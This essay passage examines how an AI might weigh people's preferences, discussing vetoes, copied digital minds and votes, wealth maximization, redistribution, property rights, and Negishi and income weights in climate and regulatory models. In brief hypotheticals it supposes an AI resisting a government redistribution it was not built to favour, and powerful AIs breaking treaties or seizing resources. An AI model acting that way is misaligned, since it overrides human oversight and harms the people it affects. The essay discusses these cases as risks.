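Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use copyright to show how agreement differs from adding up preferences. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted short stories. If the developer counts every answer equally, the majority gets its way. A contractualist could instead give the copyright holders a veto, arguing that respecting people includes taking their claims to their own work seriously. For judgments about harmful content, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people most likely to be harmed, or even putting all the weight on whoever objects most strongly.

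These proposals still involve some weighting. Levine and colleagues suggest that when negotiation requires too many resources, people could agree in advance on how much each person's welfare should count, and that equal weights might be a reasonable default. On this view, equal weights approximate what people would agree on, so someone could challenge them by showing that a real negotiation would reach a different result.

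A real negotiation might well end differently, because people with a private AI to fall back on can hold out for more, as they can in a Nash bargain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention starting from a fair bargaining position, or using stricter tests of what people could reasonably reject, but they don't choose one.

They suggest that if people never agree, an AI could follow norms people would hypothetically accept. They also think agreeing on norms is far easier than agreeing on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences. This is plausible for a rule against fraud, which nearly everyone already accepts, but less so for a rule that ranks patients for a kidney transplant.

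### Mild majorities and desperate minorities

Equal votes work worst when most people hardly care and a few care a great deal. Yudkowsky wanted a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity to be able to block a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. In an ordinary vote, the 10 percent would lose however much they had at stake. When everyone's utility is measured on a common scale and weighted equally, they can block the 60 percent if each of them has more than six times as much at stake as each member of the majority.

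To apply this rule, the AI has to measure strength. Yudkowsky mentions strong emotions and settled philosophies, but these could favor excitable or dogmatic people over someone who quietly needs a kidney. In the same essay, he also questioned whether the starting rules should always require compromise, since people might then never manage to replace them with better ones. He suggested that a strong enough win should perhaps be able to rewrite the rules entirely. This would make it easier to correct the programmers' mistakes, but it would also remove some of the minority's protection.

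Counting how strongly people feel doesn't help a minority when the majority feels strongly too. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* describes an imaginary town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim and votes on every new building. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, and many of their neighbors believe it would help send people to hell. The mosque loses the vote, and it might also lose if the town weighed how strongly everyone felt. Masley's solution is to not let the majority decide some questions at all, so that the Muslims can buy the land like anyone else.

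For similar reasons, Masley opposes putting AI models' values to a vote. In polls, more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favorably than unfavorably, although Masley allows that some of them may not know who he was. A model that matched average American opinion would also be unsure about evolution. Evolution is a question of fact, and no theory of equal standing requires an AI to settle facts by vote. The Davis example is harder to dismiss because opinions of him depend partly on values, which a vote is supposed to measure.

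A veto protects the mosque's builders, but it also lets everyone else block decisions, even over trivial objections. If the AI needed all ten people to consent to every decision, any one of them could block something the other nine badly needed, or demand payment to allow it.

Even a milder form of minority power can let a malicious few take everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested settling disagreements in an imaginary parliament whose members bargain, each with an equal chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and the other 99 percent would all choose heaven. If the talks fail, the 99 percent can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would rather have nothing, which is worth 0, so the 1 percent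 can demand every resource in exchange for leaving them alone, even though everyone has the same chance of power.

### Minds that can be copied

All these rules need a list of who counts, and digital minds could make that list very long. Shulman and Bostrom point out that methods giving every agent an equal say, based only on its preferences, might give a thermostat as much influence as a person. Excluding software that thinks and feels as people do would be much harder to justify than excluding thermostats. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.

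If such minds count equally, a person can gain influence by copying them. Suppose the rich person makes digital copies who each count as a full person and would each gain 0.01 from A. With nine copies, A wins the vote by ten to nine, and its chance in the Nash bargain rises from 0.10 to 0.53. With 45 copies, A also wins under equal weights, by 0.46 to 0.45. Since A is worth 9,950 dollars to the rich person, making nine copies to win the vote would be worth the money if each cost less than about 1,100 dollars.

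Digital minds could come to outweigh humans even without any plan to win elections. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Equal weights would then strongly favor the digital minds whenever energy was scarce. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one mind that benefits more than any human with a large number of minds that outweigh humans collectively. The difference matters for equal standing because range normalization limits the influence of a single utility monster but not the combined influence of a billion ordinary minds with one share each.

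Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. They add that equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. For instance, the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies to remove the incentive to make them. Giving every new mind an equal budget would create the same problem, and Bostrom and Shulman expect that a universal basic income would soon require limits on reproduction.

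Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, think that markets can absorb large numbers of AIs with few changes to their basic workings, but that elections can't. AI voters could quickly outnumber humans, and whoever bought the most computing power could end up with the most votes. They list several possible defenses:

- An AI that does the bidding of a particular person gets no vote, because its vote would only duplicate that person's.
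- AIs as a group can never hold more than a fixed share of the vote.
- The law limits how fast AIs can reproduce.
- Anyone who creates an AI has to give it some randomly chosen political views, or build in basic liberal values.

They would put many of these rules in a constitution so that an ordinary majority couldn't repeal them.

Denying votes to obedient AIs is the easiest of these to defend, since it takes no vote away from anyone with a will of their own. But it would still give votes to AIs that act independently and share all their maker's opinions, which is what someone trying to win an election would build. Giving new AIs random political views would address this problem, because a maker who can't predict how new voters will vote gains little by creating them. Limits on reproduction would keep every vote equal, but they might be hard to enforce without the inspections of private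 computers that Bostrom and Shulman consider necessary.

Copies could also share the original's single vote. That works at first, when they all want the same thing. But after ten years of separate lives they may disagree about everything, and each would still have only a fraction of a vote because they began as copies.

Limiting all AIs together to a fixed share of the vote raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. If AIs held at most 20 percent of the vote and outnumbered humans a hundred to one, a human vote would count 400 times as much as an AI's. Goldstein and Salib say that the best approach depends partly on whether AIs have well-being that matters morally. The cap harms nobody if they don't, but if they do, it protects humans by making nearly the whole population second-class citizens.

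## The case for letting a market decide

With a market, nobody has to decide how many votes a copied mind deserves, because a new copy has no influence until it has something to spend. Nobody needs a common scale for utility or a list of every possible outcome either. But in the ten-person example the market outcome is A, although B would add 45 times as much total utility, and anyone who wants to let a market decide has to explain why that is acceptable.

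### Is more wealth better in itself?

One explanation is that A is worth more money, and that more wealth makes a society better. In the 1970s the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that courts should decide cases to maximize wealth, measured by what people are willing and able to pay for the things they have. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked this view in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980).

To show what Posner's rule requires, Dworkin describes a candy maker whose noisy machine disturbs the doctor next door. Stopping the machine would cost the candy maker $10, and the noise costs the doctor $9. If they could bargain for free, the machine would keep running no matter who had the legal right, because the candy maker could afford to buy the doctor's consent. If bargaining costs more than $1, it isn't worth it, so under Posner's rule the judge should give the right to the candy maker, and the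 doctor gets nothing. An AI follows the same rule if it acts on what people would pay without anyone actually paying.

Dworkin's main objection is a story about a book. Derek would sell it for $2, and Amartya would pay $3. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, and Derek gets no money. Wealth has risen by $1. But Derek is poor and ill, and would part with one of his few comforts only because he needs medicine, while Amartya is rich and will probably never read the book. Dworkin doesn't ask whether the tyrant acted rightly. He asks whether anything at all has improved:

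1. If wealth were valuable in itself, any change that increased it would be an improvement in at least one respect.
2. Moving the book increases wealth.
3. Moving the book is not an improvement in any respect.
4. Therefore wealth is not valuable in itself.

Some readers may feel that something did improve, since the book went to the person who would pay more for it. Dworkin suspects they are assuming Amartya will enjoy it more. That would be a gain in utility, and Posner accepted that wealth can rise while utility falls.

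Another reply is that a legal system designed to increase wealth would forbid the theft, because people produce and trade more when their property is secure. Dworkin calls this evasive because it addresses which rules create the most wealth over time, while he is asking whether the extra dollar is worth anything once it exists. The example seems decisive on that question, since it is hard to find even a small benefit in Derek's loss.

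Defenders of wealth maximization also appeal to the veil of ignorance. Someone who didn't know which of the ten people they would be, and cared only about average dollars, would choose A, which averages $995 per person, compared with $439 for B. Dworkin answers that a dollar does more for someone who has less money, so a sensible person behind the veil would choose a rule much closer to one that protects whoever is worst off.

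Posner replied to Dworkin in *The Value of Wealth* (1980) and later argued that rules encouraging production and exchange supply the means for most other goals. Dworkin's example of Derek's book is no objection to that argument. But if wealth matters only for what it leads to, its defenders have to say what that is and show that wealth leads to it.

### What people know but can't say

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that markets make use of knowledge that no planner could collect. His argument, from *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), goes roughly like this:

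1. Using resources well requires knowing facts about particular times and places, and these are scattered among millions of people.
2. People reveal such facts when they decide what to buy, sell and make at the prices they face.
3. A planner has no other way to get them.
4. Therefore markets should decide how to use resources.

Hayek gave the examples of a shipper who makes a living by using cargo space that would otherwise be empty, and an estate agent who relies on opportunities that last a few days. A central office could not use their knowledge, because it would be out of date on arrival and because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot".

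That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and prices summarize this. Suppose a source of tin dries up, or someone finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, so manufacturers use less tin, and the makers of substitutes expand. Almost none of them needs to know why tin became scarcer. Hayek called it a marvel that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without anyone giving an order.

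A capable AI could undermine the claim that planners can get this knowledge only from markets. It could read every shipping schedule and might predict what people want before they know it. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI will get much better at combining information, but they doubt that it can replace markets in drawing information out of people. Much of what workers and consumers know is tacit, meaning that they can act on it but can't put it into words. Goldstein and Salib add a stronger claim from Hayek's later work, that some of the information doesn't exist until a person faces a price and chooses.

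Even if people's market choices don't exist until they make them, an AI might still predict those choices, as forecasters predict storms before they form. After studying millions of purchases, it might guess what Ann would buy at a given price about as well as Ann could. But it would have learned this from people who were spending their own money, and it would need a steady supply of new choices to learn from because, as Hayek stressed, economic problems arise when circumstances change. An AI could probably do without many particular markets, but abolishing all of them and relying on what people used to want would be much riskier.

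Even if Hayek is completely right, his argument supports using prices, but it doesn't support giving rich people more weight. An AI that knew everyone's wealth could divide each of the ten people's bids by the bidder's wealth and still use all the information in the bids. B easily beats A when both are measured this way, as percentages of wealth.

People would still have a reason to bid honestly. The pivotal mechanism works just as well if the AI multiplies each bid by a weight the bidder can't affect, then charges each bidder the weighted loss their bid causes others, divided by the bidder's own weight. Hayek observed that even a single mind with all the facts would need to attach numbers to resources, much like prices, to keep track of what each was worth. His argument doesn't require those numbers to reflect who is rich.

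If the AI discounts a person's bids more heavily the more they own, earning money buys them less influence than it otherwise would. Because people can affect their own wealth, this gives them less reason to earn.

### Efficiency first, redistribution separately

Many economists would therefore let markets run and use taxes to help the poor. They can cite the second welfare theorem, under which a competitive market can reach any allocation that leaves no room for a Pareto improvement, given the right starting distribution of wealth. The theorem assumes that people prefer mixtures of goods to extremes, that production has no economies of scale and no side effects on outsiders, and that a government can use lump-sum transfers, which are payments that don't depend on anything people do. In terms of Negishi weights, the government can choose any weights and redistribute wealth until the market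 outcome matches them.

The result can change even if the ten people's wealth remains unequal. If the government moved $95,000 from the rich person to the other nine, each of the nine would have about $20,600. Together they would bid $9,023 for B, and the rich person would bid $9,005 for A, so the AI would carry out B.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, explain why it is better to move money than to favor the poor in each decision:

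1. Taking money from people according to their income discourages them from earning, whether a tax or a legal rule does it.
2. A rule that favors the poor also causes waste in whatever activity it governs.
3. An income tax can move the same amount of money without that waste.
4. Therefore the rules should be efficient, and taxes should do the redistributing.

Suppose high earners pay 30 percent of their income in tax, and a biased legal rule transfers another 1 percent to the poor. They keep 69 cents of each extra dollar. If an efficient rule replaced the biased one and the tax rose to 31 percent, they would still keep 69 cents, so they would work just as hard, and society would avoid the waste caused by the biased rule.

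Kaplow and Shavell work through a fuller example about accidents, in which incomes are spread evenly from zero to $100,000. Under an efficient rule, people who cause harm pay for all of it, and accidents and precautions cost each person $1,000 on average. Under a biased rule, courts charge rich people more for the same harm and poor people less, so the rich take too many precautions and the poor too few.

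| Dollars per person | No income | Income of 100,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rule: accident costs | 500 | 2,000 | 1,250 |
| Biased rule: income tax | −2,000 | 18,000 | 8,000 |
| Efficient rule: accident costs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Efficient rule: income tax | −2,500 | 19,000 | 8,250 |

Under both systems the poorest people come out $1,500 ahead and the richest pay $20,000 in total. People at every income in between also do equally well under either system, so nobody has a reason to work more or less under one than the other. But the government collects $250 more per person with the efficient rule, which it can use to make everyone better off.

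An AI that gives poor people extra weight is like a court that charges people according to their income. The AI could instead carry out A while the government taxed the rich person enough to compensate the other nine. The result would be the same as if the rich person had paid them for their consent.

This works only if the tax arrives. Suppose the AI counts everyone equally and has to choose between B and A, with some chance that a tax will follow A. If the tax would pay the nine just enough to make up for losing B, A is the better choice only when the tax is at least 98.8 percent certain. If it would give them the whole 9,950 dollars that A is worth to the rich person, 47 percent is enough. (That second figure flatters A, because a government willing to tax that much could also do so under B.)

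Kaplow and Shavell answer the worry about politics only briefly. They doubt that courts could redistribute much money without legislators noticing, and legislators who opposed redistribution would presumably stop it. That is a reasonable point about courts, which publish their decisions, but an AI might make millions of small decisions a day that no legislator sees. Weights that favored the poor could therefore survive in an AI even where a redistributive tax would fail. An AI that favored the rich could go unnoticed for the same reason.

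The order of events matters even more if someone builds wealth weights into the AI and never updates them. If the rich person has a permanent weight of 100 and each of the others has a weight of 1, moving $95,000 from the rich person to the other nine lowers the weighted sum by 3.5, because the present distribution already maximizes the sum under those weights. With equal weights, the same transfer raises the sum by 6.4. An AI with the permanent wealth weights would advise against the transfer, and might resist it if it had the power. So a government that plans to redistribute later has to make sure the weights will change with people's wealth.

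Goldstein and Salib ask whether the rich would keep a promise to share. They use a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the rich offer transfers when a revolution seems likely. The poor know the offer will lapse once the danger passes, so they reject it and revolt. Democracy solves the problem because voters set the taxes, and their votes are hard to take away.

If AI-run police and armies made revolution impossible, the rich would lose this reason to share. Goldstein and Salib think it is hard to say whether that will happen. New weapons might strengthen citizens as well as states, and AIs with their own goals and little wealth might also demand transfers. Neither possibility is very reassuring for poor people, because cheap weapons are dangerous to everybody and the AIs might bargain for transfers to themselves rather than to the poor.

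Their other reply is more convincing. If most people lose their income to automation, most voters will want redistribution, and a single company that owned all the AI labor would be easy to tax or expropriate. People therefore have good reason to protect elections before relying on any plan that promises to compensate them later.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that even a perfect AI planner could not, in principle, beat the market. Markets already produce efficient outcomes when there are no market failures, and lump-sum transfers can produce any distribution of wealth. The conclusion depends heavily on those transfers, which governments hardly ever use. A tax that doesn't discourage work has to be based on what people could earn rather than what they do earn. Tax offices don't know what people could earn, but an AI might be able to work it out. Better AI could therefore make the argument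 more realistic, though a government would then have to tax a teacher who could have been a banker as if she were one.

An income tax also can't fix some harms, however well it works. Suppose an AI directs medical research toward the illnesses of people who can pay. The tax sends money to the poor in general, but most of them don't have a neglected disease, and those who do can't buy a treatment that nobody has developed.

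### Trade as an answer to Deep Democracy

Defenders of markets can reply to John that trade already does what he wants from Deep Democracy, and in far more detail than a vote. A voter has to express opinions on hundreds of subjects by choosing between a few parties. In a market, the same person decides separately about each meal, job and apartment, and can trade things they care about less for things they care about more.

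The natural remedy for rich people having more to trade with is to redistribute wealth and keep the trading. The $95,000 transfer let the ten people express how much they cared, and B won without anyone having to measure utility or count votes. This works well for things people can buy separately, but less well for a choice everyone has to live with, because trade then needs something like the pivotal mechanism, which is vulnerable to collusion and doesn't compensate losers.

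Trade also depends on people wanting different things. Goldstein and Salib discuss a worry they attribute to the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. Suppose two civilizations each want as much of the universe as possible, value every additional part equally and don't mind waiting. Any exchange that gives one more leaves the other with less, so they have no reason to trade after the first division. Goldstein and Salib reply that both could still gain by specializing. One could work on propulsion and the other on turning matter into computers, and faster progress would bring more of the universe within reach of both.

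Specializing increases the total, but each side's share still depends on what it brought to the deal. The same difficulty affects another of their arguments, that early advantages don't last. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie once dominated oil and steel, while neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, but an owner who sells an oil field receives its price. The oil can therefore change hands many times without making the first owner poorer or reducing that owner's influence under wealth weighting.

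### Spending what one owns

Some people would object to the $95,000 transfer itself, on the ground that the money belongs to the rich person. Nozick gave the best-known version of this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On his theory, a person is entitled to something if they acquired it without wronging anyone or received it voluntarily from someone who was entitled to it. It doesn't matter how equal or unequal the result is. Applied to an AI, the argument runs:

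1. People are entitled to what they acquired justly or received from its rightful owners.
2. Being entitled to something includes being free to spend it as one likes.
3. An AI that ignores what people would pay takes away part of that freedom.
4. Therefore an AI should let people's spending determine what it does.

Nozick supports the claim about freedom with an example. He starts from any distribution of money that seems fair, including an equal one. A million people each choose to pay 25 cents to see the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. The fans paid knowingly and willingly, so it is hard to say whom the new inequality wrongs. Preventing it would require a government to keep interfering with people's choices.

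This argument supports actual payment much better than it supports wealth weights. Chamberlain gets rich because his fans choose to give him their money. If an AI only estimates what the rich person would pay for A and then carries out A, the rich person pays nothing and the other nine haven't consented. Nozick's theory would also condemn the tyrant who took Derek's book, even though the taking increased wealth by Posner's measure. Owning a million dollars gives someone the right to offer up to that amount, but not to have a public decision go their way for free.

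The premise that wealth was justly acquired is doubtful for many actual fortunes, because conquest, slavery and fraud contributed to them. Nozick agreed that such wrongs call for correction. He suggested, as a rough rule of thumb, that organizing society to benefit the worst-off group might sometimes be a reasonable way to correct them, since victims of past injustice are more likely to be in that group. His theory therefore protects existing holdings only if they were justly acquired and transferred, and an AI that took everyone's present wealth as its starting point would ignore that condition.

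Inherited wealth is harder to defend as a basis for influence. In 1974 Nozick treated a bequest like any other gift, and the giver's freedom does matter. But an heir to a billion dollars can have 100,000 times as much influence as someone with $10,000 without having produced or risked anything. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick came to think that inherited inequality was unfair when it passed down through many generations. He proposed letting people leave their children what they had added themselves, but not what they had inherited.

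Automation raises a different problem because it can shift wealth without any gift or theft. Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that automation often lowers workers' incomes and may raise those of entrepreneurs and shareholders. He thinks displaced workers are sacrificed for efficiency and that society owes them something in return. They can't fully insure themselves against losing a job, or buy the sense of purpose and companionship it gave them.

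Suppose the nine poor people's wealth depends on work that the rich person's machines take over. Each of them drops from $10,000 to $5,000, and the rich person gains the other $45,000. The rich person now counts 209 times as much as each of them, up from 100. Nobody broke a contract or stole anything, so the change is just under Nozick's theory. Yet the nine lost half their wealth and more than half their relative influence because a machine could do their jobs, which seems a poor reason for an AI to care less about what they want.

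How far this will go is uncertain. The World Inequality Lab's figures on the growing share of the very richest mostly cover years before today's AI. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that AI need not make human work worthless. If AIs are used for more valuable tasks, it is worth hiring people for the rest, and wages can even rise as AIs become more productive. They acknowledge that this reverses if AIs run on the same scarce resources that people need to survive. A data center might then outbid a town for electricity.

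In that case the town would be in the right under Nozick's theory. He held that no one may take ownership of a resource if that leaves others worse off than they would be had it remained free to use, so the owner of the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes. If the owners of AI came to control most of the world's land and energy, and others could no longer afford to live, the theory would no longer protect those holdings. It would still allow a great deal of inequality short of that point.

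Who owns the AIs would matter as much as what the AIs can do. Goldstein and Salib distinguish worlds in which a government owns one dominant AI, a few companies compete, cheap AI is widely available, or billions of AIs own themselves. They add that taxes affect which world comes about, because people who receive a share of the gains can buy a share of the machines. Using taxes to share the gains is sensible, but it relies on the kind of redistribution that Nozick thought wrongful.

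### A rule the powerful will accept

People who reject Nozick's theory of property might still respect existing holdings in order to avoid a fight. The economist Robin Hanson makes a case for this in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that powerful AIs with the wrong values would be a disaster. With the step from peace to holdings filled in, the argument is:

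1. People and AIs with very different values can live in peace if they share laws that protect everyone's property.
2. Powerful people and AIs will accept laws that protect what they have, and will fight rules that take it away.
3. Such a fight would be worse for nearly everyone than unequal influence.
4. Therefore an AI should respect existing holdings.

Hanson compares fear of AIs to fear of foreigners. Our ancestors could keep the peace only with people who looked and acted like them, but trade, contracts, laws and treaties now let strangers deal with each other safely. The two sides have to understand the rules and know what to expect, but they don't have to share values. He also compares choosing future AIs to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees would want to know whether things were cheap and whether anyone was likely to rob them, and few would look up how the inhabitants answer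 surveys about values.

Hanson admits that law doesn't protect people from being outbid. After cars replaced horses as transport, most horses could no longer earn their keep. Richer newcomers, human or not, might one day buy up every house with a sea view. He answers that modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants, since interest rates have long been high. That may reassure people with savings, but many in the poorer half of the world's population have nothing to invest.

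Shared laws also have to hold even when AIs are much stronger than people. People keep treaties partly because they would lose something by breaking them, and an AI that could easily win any conflict might lose nothing. Hanson suggests that AIs use the same institutions among themselves as they use with humans, so that an AI that robbed people would weaken the rules that protect it from other AIs. This seems promising if there are many AIs of similar strength, but much less so if one dominates.

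To assume that the powerful will accept existing holdings is to confuse wealth with power. Suppose the nine poor people could seize the AI by force with a 60 percent chance of success. Fighting would give each of them an expected gain of 0.03, before counting the damage. They would get nothing from a market in which the rich person outbids them, so they might well prefer to fight. To keep the peace, the rich person would have to pay them up to about 305 dollars each. If they had no chance of winning, the rich person would not have to pay them anything. A rule designed to avoid conflict therefore follows the balance of force, which may differ from the distribution of wealth.

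For the same reason, the outcome is hard to call fair. Shulman and Bostrom's worry about "might makes right" applies to property as much as to bargaining. The others might give in because the rich person would resist losing A, but that resistance gives them no reason to think they ought to.

In *Efficient Isn't Moral*, Hanson describes economic efficiency as a tool for finding deals that tend to get everyone more of what they want. He says it leads to moral outcomes only to the extent that people want to be moral. He would count the wants of anyone who could take part in a deal, including racists and slave owners, because leaving them out would make it harder to find deals they would accept. Korinek describes how markets can go wrong when people's scruples differ. If most firms refuse to do something harmful but profitable, the business goes to whichever firm objects least.

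When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament paid the slave owners £20 million and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. The money helped overcome the owners' opposition, and abolition went ahead without a civil war, so it may well have been worth paying. But the owners received it because they had the influence to obstruct the law, while the enslaved people, who had the best claim to compensation, had no such influence.

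## What happened when climate models and regulators chose weights

Climate economists have already done much of what the designer of a global AI would have to do. They wrote a weighted sum of utilities for the whole world, chose the weights, and used a computer to find the policy that maximizes the sum.

### Why climate models adopted Negishi weights

*A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies* (Nordhaus and Yang, 1996) introduced RICE, a model that divides the world into regions. Each region produces goods, emits carbon dioxide and loses some output as the planet warms. To find the best cooperative policy, an imaginary planner decides how much each region consumes, invests and spends on cutting emissions. Utility is the logarithm of consumption per person, and the planner discounts later utility by 3 percent a year.

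If the planner gave everyone a weight of 1, moving a dollar from the United States to China would add about 50 times as much utility as it took away, because income per person in China was 2 percent of the US level in the model's data for 1990. The planner would keep moving money until incomes were equal, regardless of what happened to the climate.

*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) quotes several modelers who saw this as a problem. In a later version of RICE, money could cross borders only as technology transfers, and with equal weights the richest region's capital "inundates" that channel. Another team wrote that without Negishi weights, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

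Negishi weights, which equal one over each person's marginal utility of money, remove the planner's reason to redistribute money. With the 1990 figures, an American's utility would count about 50 times as much as a Chinese person's, so a dollar would add the same amount to the weighted sum in either country. Nordhaus and Yang wanted to start from the world economy as it was and wrote that they chose the weights "not as a brief for the existing international distribution".

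With one permanent weight per region, the model still moved unrealistic amounts of capital between regions, and Nordhaus and Yang noted that other ways of solving it would have done the same. They therefore limited each region's foreign debts and deficits. Carbon prices then differed between regions, so they recalculated the weights for every period to produce a single world carbon price as well as to prevent transfers.

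The weights also affect how the model counts harm. A billion dollars of lost harvests lowers the weighted sum by the same amount in Africa as in the United States, although the loss reduces Africans' utility far more.

### Stanton's critique and the modelers' defense

Stanton argues that these models are "trying to have it both ways". They use a discount rate of

r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is the rate at which the model discounts utility merely because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. If ρ is 1.5 percent, η is 1.5 and g is 2 percent, the discount rate is 4.5 percent a year, and two-thirds of that comes from future people being richer. The model therefore gives a dollar less weight when it goes to a richer generation, but it makes no such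 adjustment between rich and poor countries.

Stanton also thinks that most people who use the results don't know about the weights. Technical descriptions refer to equalizing the "shadow price of capital", so a minister who reads that a carbon price is optimal won't learn that the calculation puts more weight on welfare in rich countries. Stanton would accept the weights if modelers explained them clearly, and suggests publishing results with and without them. Modelers could also openly maximize money, which would also remove diminishing utility between generations, or use models that simulate policies without maximizing anything.

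*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2026) sets out two defenses. One is that the model only describes what an efficient world market would do. William Nordhaus himself wrote that if the distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximization is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling moral force. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it needs a further reason to recommend the model's carbon price to governments.

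The other defense is that governments can handle inequality separately, through transfers. Lang replies that this doesn't work well for climate policy, because people's willingness to pay to prevent warming depends on their income. Redistribution would therefore change the efficient amount of emissions cuts, making the model's answer wrong. Lang also cites work showing that recalculating the weights in every period distorts the choice between saving and spending, so the result may not even be efficient.

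The modelers' political worry was reasonable, since rich countries are not about to equalize the world's incomes. But a modeler can account for that without lowering the weight of poor people, by giving everyone a weight of 1 and forbidding the planner to make transfers.

### Carbon prices under both sets of weights

Lang compared Negishi weights with equal weights in a newer version of RICE that has 12 regions and runs from 2005 to 2595. The model uses an elasticity of 1.5, discounts future utility by 1.5 percent a year, and doesn't let regions send money to one another. Lang ran the comparison first with one carbon price for the whole world, then with prices that could differ between regions.

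| | Carbon price in 2025, dollars per ton | Peak warming | Total emissions compared with Negishi weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | 25 | 3.00°C | |
| Equal weights, one world price | 29 | 2.93°C | 5% lower |
| Equal weights, separate prices | From 5 in Africa to 338 in the US | 2.60°C | 21% lower |

Separate prices make a large difference because a dollar spent on cutting emissions reduces utility more in a poor region. The planner sets each price so that avoiding the last ton reduces utility by the same amount everywhere. The US price is about 68 times Africa's, close to the 2025 ratio of their Negishi weights, which was roughly 70. The European Union would pay 199 dollars a ton, China 32 and India 10. The poorest regions would emit more than under Negishi weights, but the extra cuts in richer regions would be larger than this increase.

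Equal weights raise a single world price by only about 15 percent. Lang traces almost all of this increase to Africa, which has the highest climate damage relative to its economy and the fastest population growth. When Lang removed Africa from the equal-weight sum, peak warming returned to 3.00°C. The same happened when Lang kept Africa in but assumed that warming damaged its economy no more than it damaged the US economy.

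Lang also calculated the world price that each region would choose if only its own welfare counted. Africa would choose 64 dollars for 2025, the European Union 63, the United States 30, China 13 and Russia 7. Under some simplifying assumptions, including logarithmic utility, using Negishi weights amounts to averaging these preferences in proportion to wealth, while using equal weights amounts to averaging them in proportion to population. Lang compares the two rules to "one dollar, one vote" and "one person, one vote".

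For example, suppose the world has a rich North and a poor South. The South has 3.7 times as many people, and each Northerner is 3.2 times as rich as a Southerner, which is Lang's estimate for 2023. If the South wants a carbon price of 60 dollars and the North wants 30, wealth weighting gives about 46 dollars and equal weighting about 54. If the South wants 30 and the North 60, wealth weighting gives about 44 and equal weighting about 36. Counting poor people equally leads to a stricter climate policy only if they want a stricter one than rich people do. They might not if warming hurt them less or if they had to make most of the cuts.

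The result for a single price depends on how badly warming will hurt Africa, which is hard to estimate. Nordhaus and Yang warned in 1996 that their figures for how damage varies between countries were highly conjectural. Lang used only one model, which leaves out inequality within each of its 12 regions. The finding of higher prices for rich regions is more reliable, because it follows directly from the income gap.

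The discount rate, which determines how much people count based on when they live, affects the single price more than regional weights do. Lowering the rate from 1.5 percent to 0.1 percent raises the price about fourfold, to 100 dollars under Negishi weights and 121 under equal weights. Switching between the two sets of weights changes the price by about a fifth at most.

Allowing some transfers between countries changes the best carbon price again. At climate summits in Copenhagen and Paris, rich countries promised poorer ones 100 billion dollars a year. *Welfare-Maximizing Climate Policy and the Role of Climate Finance* (Lang, 2024) found that if this money paid for emissions cuts in developing countries, the best single price under equal weights would rise from 29 dollars to 54, because poor countries would no longer have to pay for all their own cuts. Under Negishi weights there is no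 reason to send the money, since moving a dollar between countries doesn't raise total weighted welfare. With unlimited transfers, a planner using equal weights would make everyone equally rich, and a single world price would then be best.

### Weights on dollars

Regulators' cost-benefit analysis adds up dollars, so it favors the rich unless someone adds weights that correct for income. Weights have the opposite effect in climate models, which add up utilities and so count people equally until someone adds Negishi weights. "Unweighted" therefore means equal treatment in a climate model but not in a cost-benefit analysis.

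In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, revised Circular A-4, its guide to cost-benefit analysis. The revision allowed agencies to multiply the costs and benefits of each income group by

weight = (group's median income / US median income)^−1.4

The exponent is the elasticity of marginal utility with a minus sign. A group with a tenth of the median income gets a weight of 10 to the power of 1.4, or about 25, and a group with ten times the median income gets about 0.04. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) explains that the weights are meant to make a dollar of impact represent the same welfare whoever receives it.

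The choice of elasticity matters a great deal:

| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Weight at a tenth of the reference income | Weight at ten times the reference income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logarithmic utility | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1.24 | Layard and colleagues' happiness surveys | 17 | 0.06 |
| 1.4 | US guidance of 2023 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | Lang's version of RICE | 32 | 0.03 |

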